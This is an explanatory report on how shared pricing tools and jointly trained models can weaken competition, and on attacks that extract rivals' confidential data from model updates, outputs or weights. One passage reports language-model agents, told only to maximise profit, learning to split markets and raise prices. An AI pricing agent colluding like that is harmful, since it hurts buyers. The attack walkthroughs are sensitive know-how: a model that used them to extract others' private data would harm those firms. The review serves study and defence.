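In 2014 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Informed Sources and five petrol retailers. Under the settlement, Coles left the platform in April 2016 and lost access to its rivals' price data, while BP, Caltex, Woolworths and 7-Eleven stayed. The Commission expected more competition, but Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that competition weakened. Margins rose by 5.9 cents a litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its rivals, increases of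 roughly 50%. Coles lost a third of its market share, and its rivals' shares grew by 45% on average. Coles's daily profit rose by only 4%, while its rivals' profits rose by 38 to 77%.

Informed Sources responded to the settlement by sending people to write down Coles's prices, usually once a day at about three-quarters of its stations. The remaining subscribers could therefore still track Coles's prices, but Coles could not track theirs as closely. Byrne and colleagues argue that Coles became slower to change its prices and that its rivals knew this.

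Suppose two petrol stations stand at opposite ends of a road, and each earns a margin of 10 cents a litre from half of the drivers. Now one station, the slow one, has to set its price first and keep it, while the fast one can see that price and respond. In the researchers' model, the slow station raises its margin to 15 cents because it expects the other to raise its price too, though by less. The fast station sets a margin of 12.5 cents and attracts 62.5% of the drivers. Both earn more than before, and the fast station gains more, as in Melbourne.

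The researchers had daily prices for 682 stations, so they could look for a change as soon as Coles left the platform. They had no unaffected city for comparison, because Coles left in Sydney too, but there were no mergers or large swings in the oil price during the period. Two of the five researchers had worked for the Commission on the case and a third had worked for 7-Eleven, so their interests at least differed.

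The result doesn't mean the platform was good for drivers. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues conclude in *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* (2024) that removing only one participant may not disrupt coordination. According to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026), early follow-up work suggests that leaving more than one firm uninformed could help consumers. An authority that made Cole quit the cement project might likewise fail to disrupt coordination if Ash and Beck kept a model that could still predict Cole's prices.

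Retailers can also learn to coordinate without a private platform. In Perth, a state rule lets stations change prices only once a day, and the government publishes those prices. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) uses 15 years of prices from every station in the city. Over three years, the dominant firms used experimental price increases to show rivals when to change prices and by how much, and retail margins grew. The University of Liverpool compares the later rise in Melbourne to the one in Perth. Retailers in both cities took years to settle on a pattern, so a study covering only the first few months after rivals began sharing data could easily find no effect.

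### Pricing software at German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database, so no station needs a private data pool to track its neighbours' prices. AI pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) describes a study by Clark, Ershov, Stephanie Assad and Lei Xu, which was published in full in 2024.

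The researchers could not see which stations had bought the software, so they treated stations that abruptly changed their behaviour, for example by changing prices more often or reacting faster to rivals, as adopters. Stations that expected higher profits might have been the ones to adopt, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the decisions of its brand's headquarters, which one local market would hardly influence.

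Adopters with no competitor nearby did not increase their margins. In areas with two stations, margins stayed the same if one adopted and rose if both did. An early version of the study estimated the increase at 28% and found that it began about a year after both stations had adopted.

The stations without competitors are the most informative part of the design, because software that raised margins only by predicting demand better should have helped them too. But the researchers inferred adoption from prices, so they may have misclassified some stations. They also didn't know whether neighbouring stations had bought from the same vendor, or what data the vendor had used. The study is evidence that rivals' software can weaken competition between them, but it doesn't show whether they had to use the same software.

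### What rent-setting software did to rents

American rents are the closest thing to a test of a shared model, because RealPage's customers shared both data and software. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) used conference lists, press releases and social media to work out when each property management company adopted rent-setting software. They combined this with yearly rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, their data covered about 37,000 buildings, a quarter of which used the software.

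One study of rent-setting software tried to separate the effects of better forecasting and coordination. Better forecasting would make landlords quicker to cut rents when demand was weak and quicker to raise them when it was strong. Coordination would raise rents and leave more flats empty in both cases. In the 2008–2010 recession, landlords using the software charged less than those with comparable buildings and filled more flats, which points to better forecasting. In the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged more and had more empty flats, which either effect could explain.

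Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy, a combination that better forecasting alone would not produce. Nearby use of a competing product made no clear difference. One weakness of this comparison is that landlords may adopt the software most in places where buildings are becoming more expensive to run. Harrington (2024) proposed a similar test for court cases. If firms coordinated their decisions to adopt a pricing algorithm, the adopters' average price should rise with the number of adopters, and if each decided independently it should not.

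To deal with that, the two economists estimated how tenants in ten cities choose between homes. If a typical building raised its rent by 1%, it would lose about 3.3% of its tenants. If all the large apartment buildings in the data did so together, they would lose only 1.3%, because tenants would have fewer places to go. Landlords maximising their joint profit would therefore charge more than landlords each maximising their own. For each kind of behaviour, the economists calculated what the buildings' costs must have been to produce the observed rents, then checked which costs looked more plausible. Roughly, if landlords were competing, buildings near many users of the same software would have to be oddly expensive to run.

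For 2009 to 2017, Calder-Wang and Kim's test favoured joint profit-making among users of RealPage's YieldStar and, separately, among users of Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage did not buy until December 2017. They found no significant sign of coordination between the two groups. The estimated effect in 2019 was about $25 a month for each of 4.2 million flats. They put the yearly total at about $1.5 billion, although multiplying those figures over 12 months gives about $1.26 billion.

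The LRO result matters for shared models because LRO depended much less on rivals' confidential records. If users of both products priced as groups, using the same tool may matter more than pooling data. This evidence is suggestive at most, since LRO still used some of those records and the test compares two explanations without measuring how strongly landlords coordinated.

The study is also limited by its data, which end before RealPage launched AI Revenue Management in 2020. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software, so they could not determine how joint pricing came about. RealPage might have programmed it, but a crude model that underestimated how many tenants would move to a neighboring building could have raised rents in the same way.

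### Why the rent estimates differ

*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, estimates a much larger cost to tenants. Bisnow's *Rent-Setting Algorithms Added $3.8B To Tenants' Bills In 2023* reported the estimate as roughly $70 a month per flat and $3.8 billion in 2023.

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) calculates the cost of coordination among landlords, assuming, without testing, that they coordinated. It uses two figures from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper, in which a building that raised its rent by 1% on its own lost 4.79% of its tenants, and all the buildings lost 1.93% when they raised rents by 1% together. It then assumes that the figure for landlords falls linearly from 4.79% to 1.93% as more of them use the software, so it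 would be 3.36% where half the flats use it.

The two estimates are closer than they look, because the Council appears to have counted the users of YieldStar and LRO as one group. Calder-Wang and Kim found no evidence that the two groups coordinated with each other, but they calculated that the effect would have been about $53 a month in 2019 if all of RealPage's customers had priced jointly. The later year and the older demand figures may explain some of the remaining difference.

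Other economists think coordination raises rents only slightly in this market. Managerial Econ's *Algorithmic Pricing Paper by some middling economist* (2026) summarises a model by Luke Froeb, Steven Tschantz and Daniel Sokol, in which nearly full buildings are poor substitutes for one another. Suppose River House raises its rents and 20 tenants want to move to Park Court, which has only 8 empty flats. At least 12 can't move there, so Park Court does little to limit River House's rents even without an agreement, and an agreement between the two would raise them only slightly. An article at PYMNTS uses this to explain why Calder-Wang and Kim found an effect of only about 1.5% of rent. In the same model, sharing occupancy data makes landlords compete harder, because each responds to the actual number of empty flats instead of the average.

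This argument is a reason to expect a small effect, which would still be compatible with coordination. The argument is weaker in a downturn, when buildings have plenty of room for one another's tenants.

In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are trying to determine how far better information could explain rents without collusion. The method in their preliminary draft allows for every possible pattern of what landlords knew about demand and costs. They then look for rents so high that landlords could have sustained them only by threatening to punish anyone who undercut them. The draft's abstract gives no estimates.

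### People who receive the same advice

Landlords chose to buy the software, so it is hard to separate the effects of its advice from the reasons they wanted it. In a laboratory, researchers can assign advice at random. In *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion*, Hunold and Werner (2025) had 162 people in Düsseldorf play sellers in markets of three. In each round, every seller chose a whole-number price from 1 to 10. The seller with the lowest price sold to all 30 simulated customers, and sellers who tied for the lowest price split the sales. Each market had a 5% chance of closing after each round, so nobody knew which round would be last.

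A third of the participants got no advice. The others saw a recommended price each round, which was the same for all three sellers and could be ignored. The advice contained no information about demand or costs, and every seller could already see the others' past prices. The experiment therefore tested the effect of a common adviser without pooled data.

One algorithm recommended a price of 10 until a seller undercut it, then 1 for three rounds, then 10 again. If all three sellers follow the advice, each earns 100 a round. A seller who charges 9 instead earns 270 that round, a gain of 170, but then earns 10 instead of 100 in each of the next three rounds. Allowing for the chance that the game ends, those three rounds cost the seller about 244, so undercutting doesn't pay. Two rounds would cost only about 167, slightly less than the gain, which is too little to deter undercutting.

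The other algorithm punished price cuts mildly. If the prices were 10, 10 and 9, it recommended 9 for the next round. Once all three sellers charged the same price, it recommended 10 again.

| Advice | Average price in the cheapest group | Median group | Most expensive group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.62 | 4.42 | 4.94 |
| Harsh punishment | 1.45 | 4.71 | 7.96 |
| Gentle punishment | 1.71 | 2.77 | 3.50 |

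The gentle algorithm lowered prices because sellers kept undercutting and the recommendations fell in response. The harsh algorithm made no difference on average, but some markets became much more collusive and others more competitive. It lowered prices in markets whose members were less willing to punish unfair behaviour, as measured by a questionnaire. Only six independent groups played all three games with each kind of advice, so the estimates for the extremes are rough.

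Sellers partly followed the recommendations, raising their prices by between 0.20 and 0.57 when the recommended price rose by 1. But they didn't fully trust one another to follow the algorithm's shared plan. They charged about 3.6 less than the recommended price when that was the top price, and about 1.8 more when it was a punishment price.

RealPage's customers reportedly accepted 80 to 90% of its recommendations, which may be why there is an effect on rents but no average effect in the laboratory. Landlords who ignored RealPage's advice also gave up useful information and had to do more work, whereas participants in the Düsseldorf experiment gave up nothing by setting their own price.

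A firm can also refuse to use the algorithm altogether. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), another laboratory study, argues that refusing could be a profitable way to undercut firms that adopt it, so research that assumes every firm adopts may overstate the risk. The same applies to a shared model. Cole might do best if Ash and Beck follow the forecast while Cole sets its prices independently.

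### Pricing agents and language models

In many simulations, software sets the prices and nobody can override it. The best-known ones use a simple learning program that tries out prices and tracks how profitable each has been. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that two such programs can learn to charge high prices and punish undercutting without being told to collude. Tobias Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) compares algorithms with human sellers in laboratory markets, where algorithms can push prices above the level that humans usually reach.

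These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, in markets much simpler than real ones. Dorner concluded in 2021 that it was too early to change the law to deal with self-learning algorithms, and that a central pricing algorithm serving several firms was the more immediate danger. His first point has held up less well than his second, because language models already have general knowledge of business and need far less practice.

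Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, put language models in charge of two firms that could make the same two products. One firm could make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. The models chose quantities for 50 rounds and saw the results of the previous 15. They could write notes to themselves but not to each other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

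In a typical run with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, each firm ended up making only the product it made more cheaply, and neither re-entered the other's market. With these costs, both prices would be about 63 under ordinary competition and 70 if profit-maximising firms split the markets completely. Buyers got about 73% of the benefit they would have had under competition.

Cost differences make some specialisation efficient, but they don't explain the whole result. When the researchers narrowed the cost gap to 49 against 50, competition would have led the two firms to sell nearly equal amounts of each product, yet GPT-4.1 still split the market. Many of the six models tested also did so, although only a few cut output enough to hurt buyers. All six are now well behind the leading models.

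Lin and colleagues always paired a model with a copy of itself so that differences between models would not confuse the results. Their experiments therefore leave open whether firms that use the same model are more likely to collude than firms that use different ones, which is the most important question here. There is reason to think they are, because copies of a model tend to reach similar conclusions from similar facts, and Ash could predict Beck's decision by describing Beck's position to its own copy. An experiment could test this by pairing each model with itself and with every other model while keeping the market and the instructions the same.

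The rent study comes closest to that comparison in a real market. It found signs of joint pricing among landlords who used the same product, but none between users of different products. Different tools don't guarantee competition, though. Byrne and colleagues cite a model by Brown and MacKay in which two firms charge more when their algorithms change prices at different speeds than when the speeds are equal. Firms also may not choose the same tools, because in some simulations a firm earns more by matching its rival's price than by using its own learning program.

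### Data, tools and the missing study

The studies differ in what the rivals had in common.

| Case | Private data pooled? | Common tool? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish concrete | No, the government published prices | No | Prices up 15–20% within a year |
| Chilean petrol | No, the government published prices | No | Margins up about 9% |
| Melbourne petrol | Yes, current prices | No model | Margins up when one firm lost access |
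| Perth petrol | No | No | Margins up over three years |
| German petrol | Not known | Not known | Margins up only where competitors had also adopted |
| Rents, YieldStar | Yes | Yes | Signs of joint pricing |
| Rents, LRO | Partly | Yes | Signs of joint pricing |
| Laboratory sellers with advice | No | Yes | No average increase, or lower prices |
| Language models as sellers | No | Yes, identical models | Many split the market |

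In both the market studies and the experiments, the effect of a shared source of information or advice depended on how everyone using it responded. Margins at German stations rose only when competing stations had all adopted pricing software, and rents rose with the number of neighbours on the same software. In the laboratory, recommendations of high prices failed when sellers undercut them. Firms and people also needed time to learn how rivals would respond, although language models seem to need less. Coordination doesn't require private data, since it emerged in Perth from public prices.

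None of these studies measured prices before and after rivals began to train a model together. The rent study comes closest, but landlords who signed up with RealPage got pooled data, a recommended price and user meetings at the same time, so it can't isolate the effect of training a shared model. A better test would follow a consortium whose members joined at different times and whose model forecasts something other than price.

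If the three cement makers ran such a project, an economist could compare districts where all three sell with districts where only one does. A better forecast should help a firm in both kinds of district. If prices rose only where the firms compete, as margins did at German petrol stations, coordination would be the more likely explanation. The economist would need records from several years before and after the project, since Melbourne's retailers took about five years to settle on a new pattern.

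## Attacks that recover information from shared models

Landlords who used RealPage's software received prices but never saw the weights behind them, so the rent studies could not show what a rival might extract from a model. Computer scientists have tested this by training a model on data they know and measuring how much of that data someone without access to it could work out. They call these methods attacks, though some need only arithmetic on numbers that every participant receives.

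### What an observer can see

| What the observer has | Who has it in the cement project | What researchers have recovered from it |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's separate update | The server's operator | Whole sentences |
| The sum of the other firms' updates | Ash, once it subtracts its own | Places people visited, and traits shared by many records |
| Successive versions of the model | Ash, Beck and Cole | The arrival of a newcomer with a new kind of data |
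| The finished weights | All three, and anyone they pass them to | The subject of the training data |
| Outputs only | Anyone who can query the model | Shares of a dataset, memorised text |

The server's operator can use the separate updates to calculate everything lower in the table, while a customer of a hosted model has access only to what is in the last row.

### Rebuilding records from updates

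In the simplest case, the server's operator can calculate the exact record that produced an update. Suppose a model predicts that a house needs 0.1 tonnes of cement per square metre of floor plus 4 tonnes. Cole trains it on a single house of 140 square metres that used 22 tonnes. The model predicts 18 tonnes, which is 4 too low, so training raises the weight for floor area in proportion to 4 × 140 = 560 and the constant in proportion to 4. The operator knows the step size, so it can recover both numbers from the update. Dividing 560 by 4 gives the floor area, and adding 4 to the model's prediction for that area gives the 22 tonnes used.

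Averaging hides the record. If Cole also trains on a 100-square-metre house that took 13 tonnes, the two changes become 230 and 1.5. Dividing the first by the second gives about 153 square metres, which isn't the size of either house.

Larger models have no such shortcut, but they have far more weights, and each one gives the attacker some information about the training data. In gradient inversion, the attacker invents a record, calculates the update it would have caused, and adjusts the record until that update matches the real one. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how researchers have extended the method from single records to large batches and to many rounds of training.

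Attacks have worked much better on text than on images. In *MineGrad* (2026), 100 users jointly fine-tuned a text classifier, training an existing model further on their own data. They used LoRA, which needs less computing because it changes only a small set of added weights. The server rebuilt the training text almost perfectly from each user's update, with overlap scores at or near 1, where unrelated words would score close to 0. The models, BERT and RoBERTa, are small by current standards. For photographs, *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) found that sharing only LoRA updates makes reconstruction much more ambiguous, because many different images fit the same few numbers. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, judged that rebuilding images from updates is improbable in modern systems, even when an update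 comes from a single image. Three of the five researchers work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software.

A likely reason for the gap is that a sentence uses words from a fixed list, so an attacker can test candidates one at a time. *SOMP* (2026) reports that an earlier attack rebuilt entire batches of text exactly, although text attacks still work less well as batches grow. *TIGER* (2026) warns that such failures may reflect weak attacks and understate the real danger.

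A delivery record has only a handful of fields, so it should be easier to rebuild than a photograph. *TS-Inverse* (2025) adapts gradient inversion to models that forecast time series, such as the cement makers' model. But Cole would normally train on thousands of deliveries, over many steps, before sending anything, which should make individual records harder to recover. The danger is greatest if the firms update the model daily and a small firm has only a few new deliveries each day.

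### Checking whether a record was in the data

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard method. The attacker trains imitation models, called shadow models, some with the record and some without it. Models tend to fit the records they trained on slightly better than others, so the attacker compares how the real model and each group of shadow models handle the record. If the real model is closer to the group trained with the record, the attacker infers that the record was in its training data.

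Researchers often use AUC to score membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a record was in a model's training data. AUC is the probability that the attack rates a randomly chosen training record above a randomly chosen record the model wasn't trained on. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran one of the strongest attacks on language models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. It beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The attack gets weaker as models train on more data and repeat each record fewer times.

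Updates can reveal much more, including whether a particular person's record is in the training data. Models that take words or places as inputs often have a separate row of weights for each one, and a training step changes only the rows for items in the current records. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, used this on lists of places that people had visited in New York. Two participants trained a model together, and one checked whether the rows for every place on a known person's list had changed in the other's update. When each update covered 100 people, 99% of the lists that the attacker flagged were in the data. With 2,000 people, the figure fell to 62%, because so many people's visits together include the places on almost any list. Guessing would be right 50% of the time if half the lists tested were in the data.

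If the cement model kept a row of weights for each customer, Ash could use the same check to learn which customers Beck and Cole had supplied since the last round. Ash would only need to see which rows had changed, and wouldn't have to train any shadow models.

Drug companies have more reason than cement makers to worry about attacks that reveal individual records. *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy* (2024) applied membership inference to networks that predict molecular properties, and found that the networks can reveal whether a particular molecule was in the training data. A company considering a compound could use this attack to learn that a competitor had already tested it. The attacker needs similar data of its own, which another drug company would probably have.

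Membership tests can also recover a missing detail. Suppose Ash knows that Cole supplied 4,000 tonnes to a new stadium in May, but not the price. If the shared model trained on prices, Ash could write out the record with every price from £80 to £100 and test which version looks most like training data. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) describes using this method to guess a patient's diagnosis. The method would work poorly against a model trained on thousands of deliveries, because several nearby prices would fit about equally well.

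### Text that a language model repeats

A language model can memorise passages of its training data so completely that anyone can recover them by typing the opening words and letting the model continue. Pages of exact text are too long to be reproduced by chance. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models with public weights. Most models had not memorised most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel so fully that the book's first few words were enough to retrieve nearly all of it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, showed that text can also be extracted from some commercial chatbots despite their safeguards.

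Famous books probably appear many times in training data, in copies and quotations, while a supply contract might appear once. A clause a firm repeats in every contract would be easier to extract than the price in any one of them. Extracted passages are also a poor sample of a firm's contracts, so counting the discounts in them would not give the firm's discount rate.

### Facts about a rival's whole dataset

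Ash gains little from learning that one house took 22 tonnes. It would gain far more from learning what share of Cole's sales were discounted, what kinds of customers Cole serves, or how many of its batches fail inspection. Property inference attacks are designed to recover such facts. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* concludes that property inference poses no significant risk to privacy, because it reveals general facts about a dataset and nothing about a particular person. It is still a concern for competition, because general facts about a firm's records are what its rivals want.

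A shared model can reveal rivals' customer mix even if the pooled data never included a column for customer type. Suppose houses by small builders take 16 tonnes of cement and houses by large builders take 20, because large builders add garages. The data doesn't record the builder, so the model predicts the average, 17.6 tonnes, for every house. Ash knows the figures for small and large builders from its own deliveries, so it can work out from this one prediction that large builders built 40% of the houses in the pool, since 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 17.6. Ash supplied half the records, and half of its own houses were for large builders. Large builders must therefore account for 30% of its rivals' houses, since 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 30% = 40%.

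Real models are too complicated for this algebra, so attackers train a second model to recover the information. Researchers had already inferred such facts from models with a single owner. Melis and colleagues, and then Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko (2020) in *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, showed that participants in joint training could infer them about one another's data.

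#### Inference from updates

In the attack by Melis and colleagues, a participant compares successive versions of the model and subtracts its own contribution, which leaves the sum of everyone else's updates. It then takes records of its own, some with the property and some without, and calculates the update each kind would have produced. It trains a classifier on these examples to tell the two kinds apart, then applies the classifier to the real updates.

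The researchers tested this with two participants training a model on photographs of faces. The model was learning, for example, to recognise gender, while the attacker tried to tell which updates came from photos of people wearing glasses or of a particular race. Across 16 combinations of task and trait, AUC ranged from 0.91 to 1, even though the traits were almost uncorrelated with the tasks. The lower layers of the network had learned to separate faces by these traits anyway.

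The attack also revealed when new data entered the training. When a third participant with photos of a certain person joined at round 250, the attacker's score jumped from near 0 to almost 1. A cement maker might notice from the same signal that a rival had begun to supply data centres.

More participants make the attack harder, because the attacker sees only their combined updates. On faces, AUC was still around 0.8 with 12 participants but fell with more. Some online reviewers remained identifiable among 30 participants, probably because they used unusual words. In these tests, only the attacker and its target held data with the property. The experiments closest to the cement makers' method, in which each firm trains on all its records before sending an update, had three and five participants. In those experiments, the attack detected two people's faces and missed two others. Even a successful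 attacker may not know whose data it has detected, though with three firms there are only two candidates.

#### Inference from outputs

Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker with less access. Two parties pooled their data under encryption, and afterwards each could only query the finished model. If Ash were the attacker, it would proceed as follows.

1. Ash builds 100 imitation pools. Each combines its own records with an invented rival's, in which large builders make up a third of customers in half the pools and two-thirds in the others.
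2. It trains a shadow model on each pool.
3. It puts the same questions, at most 1,000, to every shadow model.
4. It trains a simple classifier to tell from the answers which kind of pool a model came from.
5. It puts the questions to the real model and lets the classifier decide.

In one test, each party had 2,000 US census records and the joint model predicted education. The attacker tried to tell whether one income group made up a third or two-thirds of the other party's records. It was right 98% of the time, and 96% when the researchers removed income from the data. Across five public datasets, accuracy ranged from 59% to 98%, against 50% for guessing. In a test involving something close to a commercial secret, each party had records of 5,000 Amazon products, and the attacker tried to tell whether books made up a third or two-thirds of the other party's products. It was right 61% to 86%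 of the time.

The attacker did worse at finer distinctions. When it had to choose whether women made up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the other party's records, it was right 44% to 59% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A rise in a firm's discounted share from 20% to 25% would be much harder to detect, and none of these tests covered a change that small.

How accurately an attacker can infer a trait also depends on what the model predicts. Zhang and colleagues used an invented trait, which let them control how strongly it was related to everything else in the data. When the trait was related to what the model predicted, the attack's accuracy was at least 74%. When it was related only to some of the other columns, accuracy mostly fell to about the level of guessing. The cement model predicts tonnage, so it would be more likely to expose Cole's discounts if discounted orders tended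 to be larger.

The last firm to join is especially exposed. By comparing the models from before and after a new party joined, the attacker could correctly identify the majority gender in the newcomer's records 63% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a settled group of more than two, the attacker learns less because it can't easily tell which party a property belongs to. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but the survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists an attack that still uncovers participants' private properties from the joint model.

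#### Defect rates

Mathematically, a factory's defect rate seems to be among the easier secrets to steal, though no study described here inferred one. Suppose manufacturers train a model to predict whether a batch will be defective. One weight in its last layer sets the baseline probability. Computed over all of a firm's records, the gradient on that weight equals the average predicted probability minus the actual share of defective batches. If an untrained model predicts 50% for every batch and the gradient is 0.47, the firm's defect rate is 0.50 − 0.47 = 0.03, or 3%.

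The server's operator could do this for each firm, and a participant could do it for the others combined. Further training steps make the figure less accurate, so attackers again use simulation. In *Fed-Listing* (2026), the server simulates projects with known mixes of categories and learns how the last layer's updates differ between them. *Whispers of Data* (2025) notes that a similar attack can reveal an institution's preferences.

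Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, ranked participants by the quality of their data even though encryption hid the individual updates. Their tests used image recognition. Quality meant how useful the data were for training, so a manufacturer with messy records would rank low even if its products were good.

### Shares of a dataset from a language model

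Consortia may prefer to fine-tune a language model, since much business data consists of emails, contracts and reports. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with about 7 or 8 billion weights on conversations between patients and doctors. They then tested whether an attacker could infer the share of female patients, which they had set at 30%, 50% or 70%.

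The simpler attack needs only access to the model. The attacker types the opening of a typical patient's message, has the model generate thousands of continuations, and uses the share of women among the generated patients as the estimate. The estimate from the best of the three models was off by about one percentage point. For the other two, the average error at each true share was between 2 and 6 points. Five hundred samples were enough to get within 2 points. Asking the model directly for the percentage worked poorly.

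In the second attack, the attacker fine-tunes about 35 shadow models on data with different shares of women and counts how often words such as "his" and "female" appear in their output. The attacker then compares these frequencies with the real model's to estimate the share of women in its training data.

Both attacks depend on how the owner trained the model. A model trained on whole conversations learned to write patients' messages as well as doctors' replies, while one trained only on the replies learned little about who was asking. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) added a second dataset and compared the errors with those from always guessing the middle value. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

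| True share | Text used in training | Counting outputs | Word frequencies | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female patients: 30, 50 or 70% | Whole conversation | 3.5 | 3.3 | 13 |
| Female patients: 30, 50 or 70% | Replies only | 18.1 | 10.0 | 13 |
| A kidney-function calculation: 3, 5 or 7% | Whole text | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| A kidney-function calculation: 3, 5 or 7% | Answers only | 20.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

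The attacks do clearly better than guessing when a trait is common but only slightly better when it is rare. A company assistant trained only on staff replies would leak less about its customers than one trained on entire exchanges.

Each model in these tests trained on one owner's data. An attacker in a pool would estimate the share for the whole pool and then have to subtract its own records' contribution, which magnifies the error. If Ash's estimate for the whole cement pool is off by 3.5 points, its figure for Beck and Cole together is off by 7, because they hold half the records. Its figure for Cole alone, which holds a fifth of the records, would be off by 17.5 points even if Ash knew Beck's exactly. A small participant's data is therefore somewhat harder to infer in a large pool.

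Sometimes a rival only needs to know whether a share is zero, such as whether a firm sells to a particular industry at all. *QuanText* (2026) describes attacks that could reveal this, known as property existence inference.

### What the weights add

The RealPage judgment left open whether a model's weights count as a form of its training data. The answer depends partly on how much more a rival can learn from the weights than from the model's outputs.

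Access to a model's weights seems to add little to membership inference. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) discusses how to test whether models are anonymous and notes that the leading attacks use only outputs. In an idealised model of training, the best possible attack needs only a measure of how well the model fits the target record. But the paper cautions that such tests do not cover everything that released weights expose.

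Some attacks do need the weights. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 language models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on the same unrelated web text and recorded the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. They averaged the difference over the first five words or word fragments and translated it back into words. For the model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". Adding an amplified version of the difference to a model's activations as it wrote made its text resemble the fine-tuning data.

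An AI agent that had these clues and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject for 91% of them. The best agent without the clues could ask 50 questions but identified the subject for only 39%. The first agent also found specific details for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second.

Participants in federated learning have what this method needs, the model from before training and the model from after. The method would be more useful in drug discovery, where the subject of a rival's research is secret, than among cement makers, who already know that the subject is cement. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, the agents could no longer reliably name the subject. Training on broad conversation data left little or no trace. In a large consortium, each firm's data would dilute the others' in a similar way, although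 the researchers did not test pooled data.

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried to find the training data itself. They calculated the direction in which fine-tuning had moved a model's weights, then searched a large public collection for documents that would move the weights the same way. A news classifier trained on 1,000 of these documents was right 80% of the time, compared with 65% for one trained on randomly chosen documents and 88% for one trained on the real training data. Guessing among the four categories would be right 25% of the time.

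The method found substitutes rather than the original records. By a standard measure of distance between texts, the documents it chose were barely closer to the real data than random ones (1.07 against 1.11). A rival using the method might reproduce a useful part of the model's abilities without contributing any data, but it would not learn whom Cole supplied or at what price.

### How far the results reach

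Most attacks assume that the attacker has data much like the victim's. An outside hacker is unlikely to have such data, but a rival in the same consortium almost always does. Ash has years of deliveries in the same format as Cole's, often to the same builders, so it can build realistic imitations of Cole. The imitations will mislead Ash where Cole's business differs from its own, and those differences are what Ash would most like to know about.

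A larger model can make these attacks harder or easier. Membership inference works less well on huge models trained on huge datasets, but a consortium would more often fine-tune an existing large model on a small amount of data. Morris and colleagues point out that a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, while its fine-tuning data may take up less than one gigabyte, so the model could easily memorise the data. The property inference experiments on language models only tested models with up to about 8 billion weights, far smaller than the largest models firms can now download.

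None of the property inference experiments above used a company's confidential records. They used faces, reviews, census forms, medical conversations and public product listings.

| Secret | Closest result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's product mix | Books as a share of a party's Amazon products | Shown with two parties, public data and only two possible answers |
| Its customer mix | Income and gender in census records, and patients' gender | Shown on public data |
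| Which places or customers it serves | Places people visited, from updates | Shown for individuals' movements, not customer lists |
| Whether it tested a given molecule | Membership inference on drug-discovery networks | Shown for networks that classify molecules |
| Its share of discounted sales | None. Zhang and colleagues mention sales across competitors' products only as a motive | Conjecture |
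| Its defect rate | The mix of categories in one participant's data | Conjecture, with a clear mechanism |
| Its current prices or pricing rules | None | Conjecture |
| Its planned output | None | Conjecture, unless the firm puts its plans into the training data |

The last four rows include the facts that competition authorities worry about most. Mekki's warning that algorithms can extract a rival's strategy from old data is therefore still unproven for jointly trained models, although methods for testing it exist. The lack of published examples is weak reassurance, because researchers need data they can publish and so rarely get to test real price lists, and a company that had worked out a rival's discounts from a shared model would have good reason to keep that secret.

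## Protective methods and how far they work

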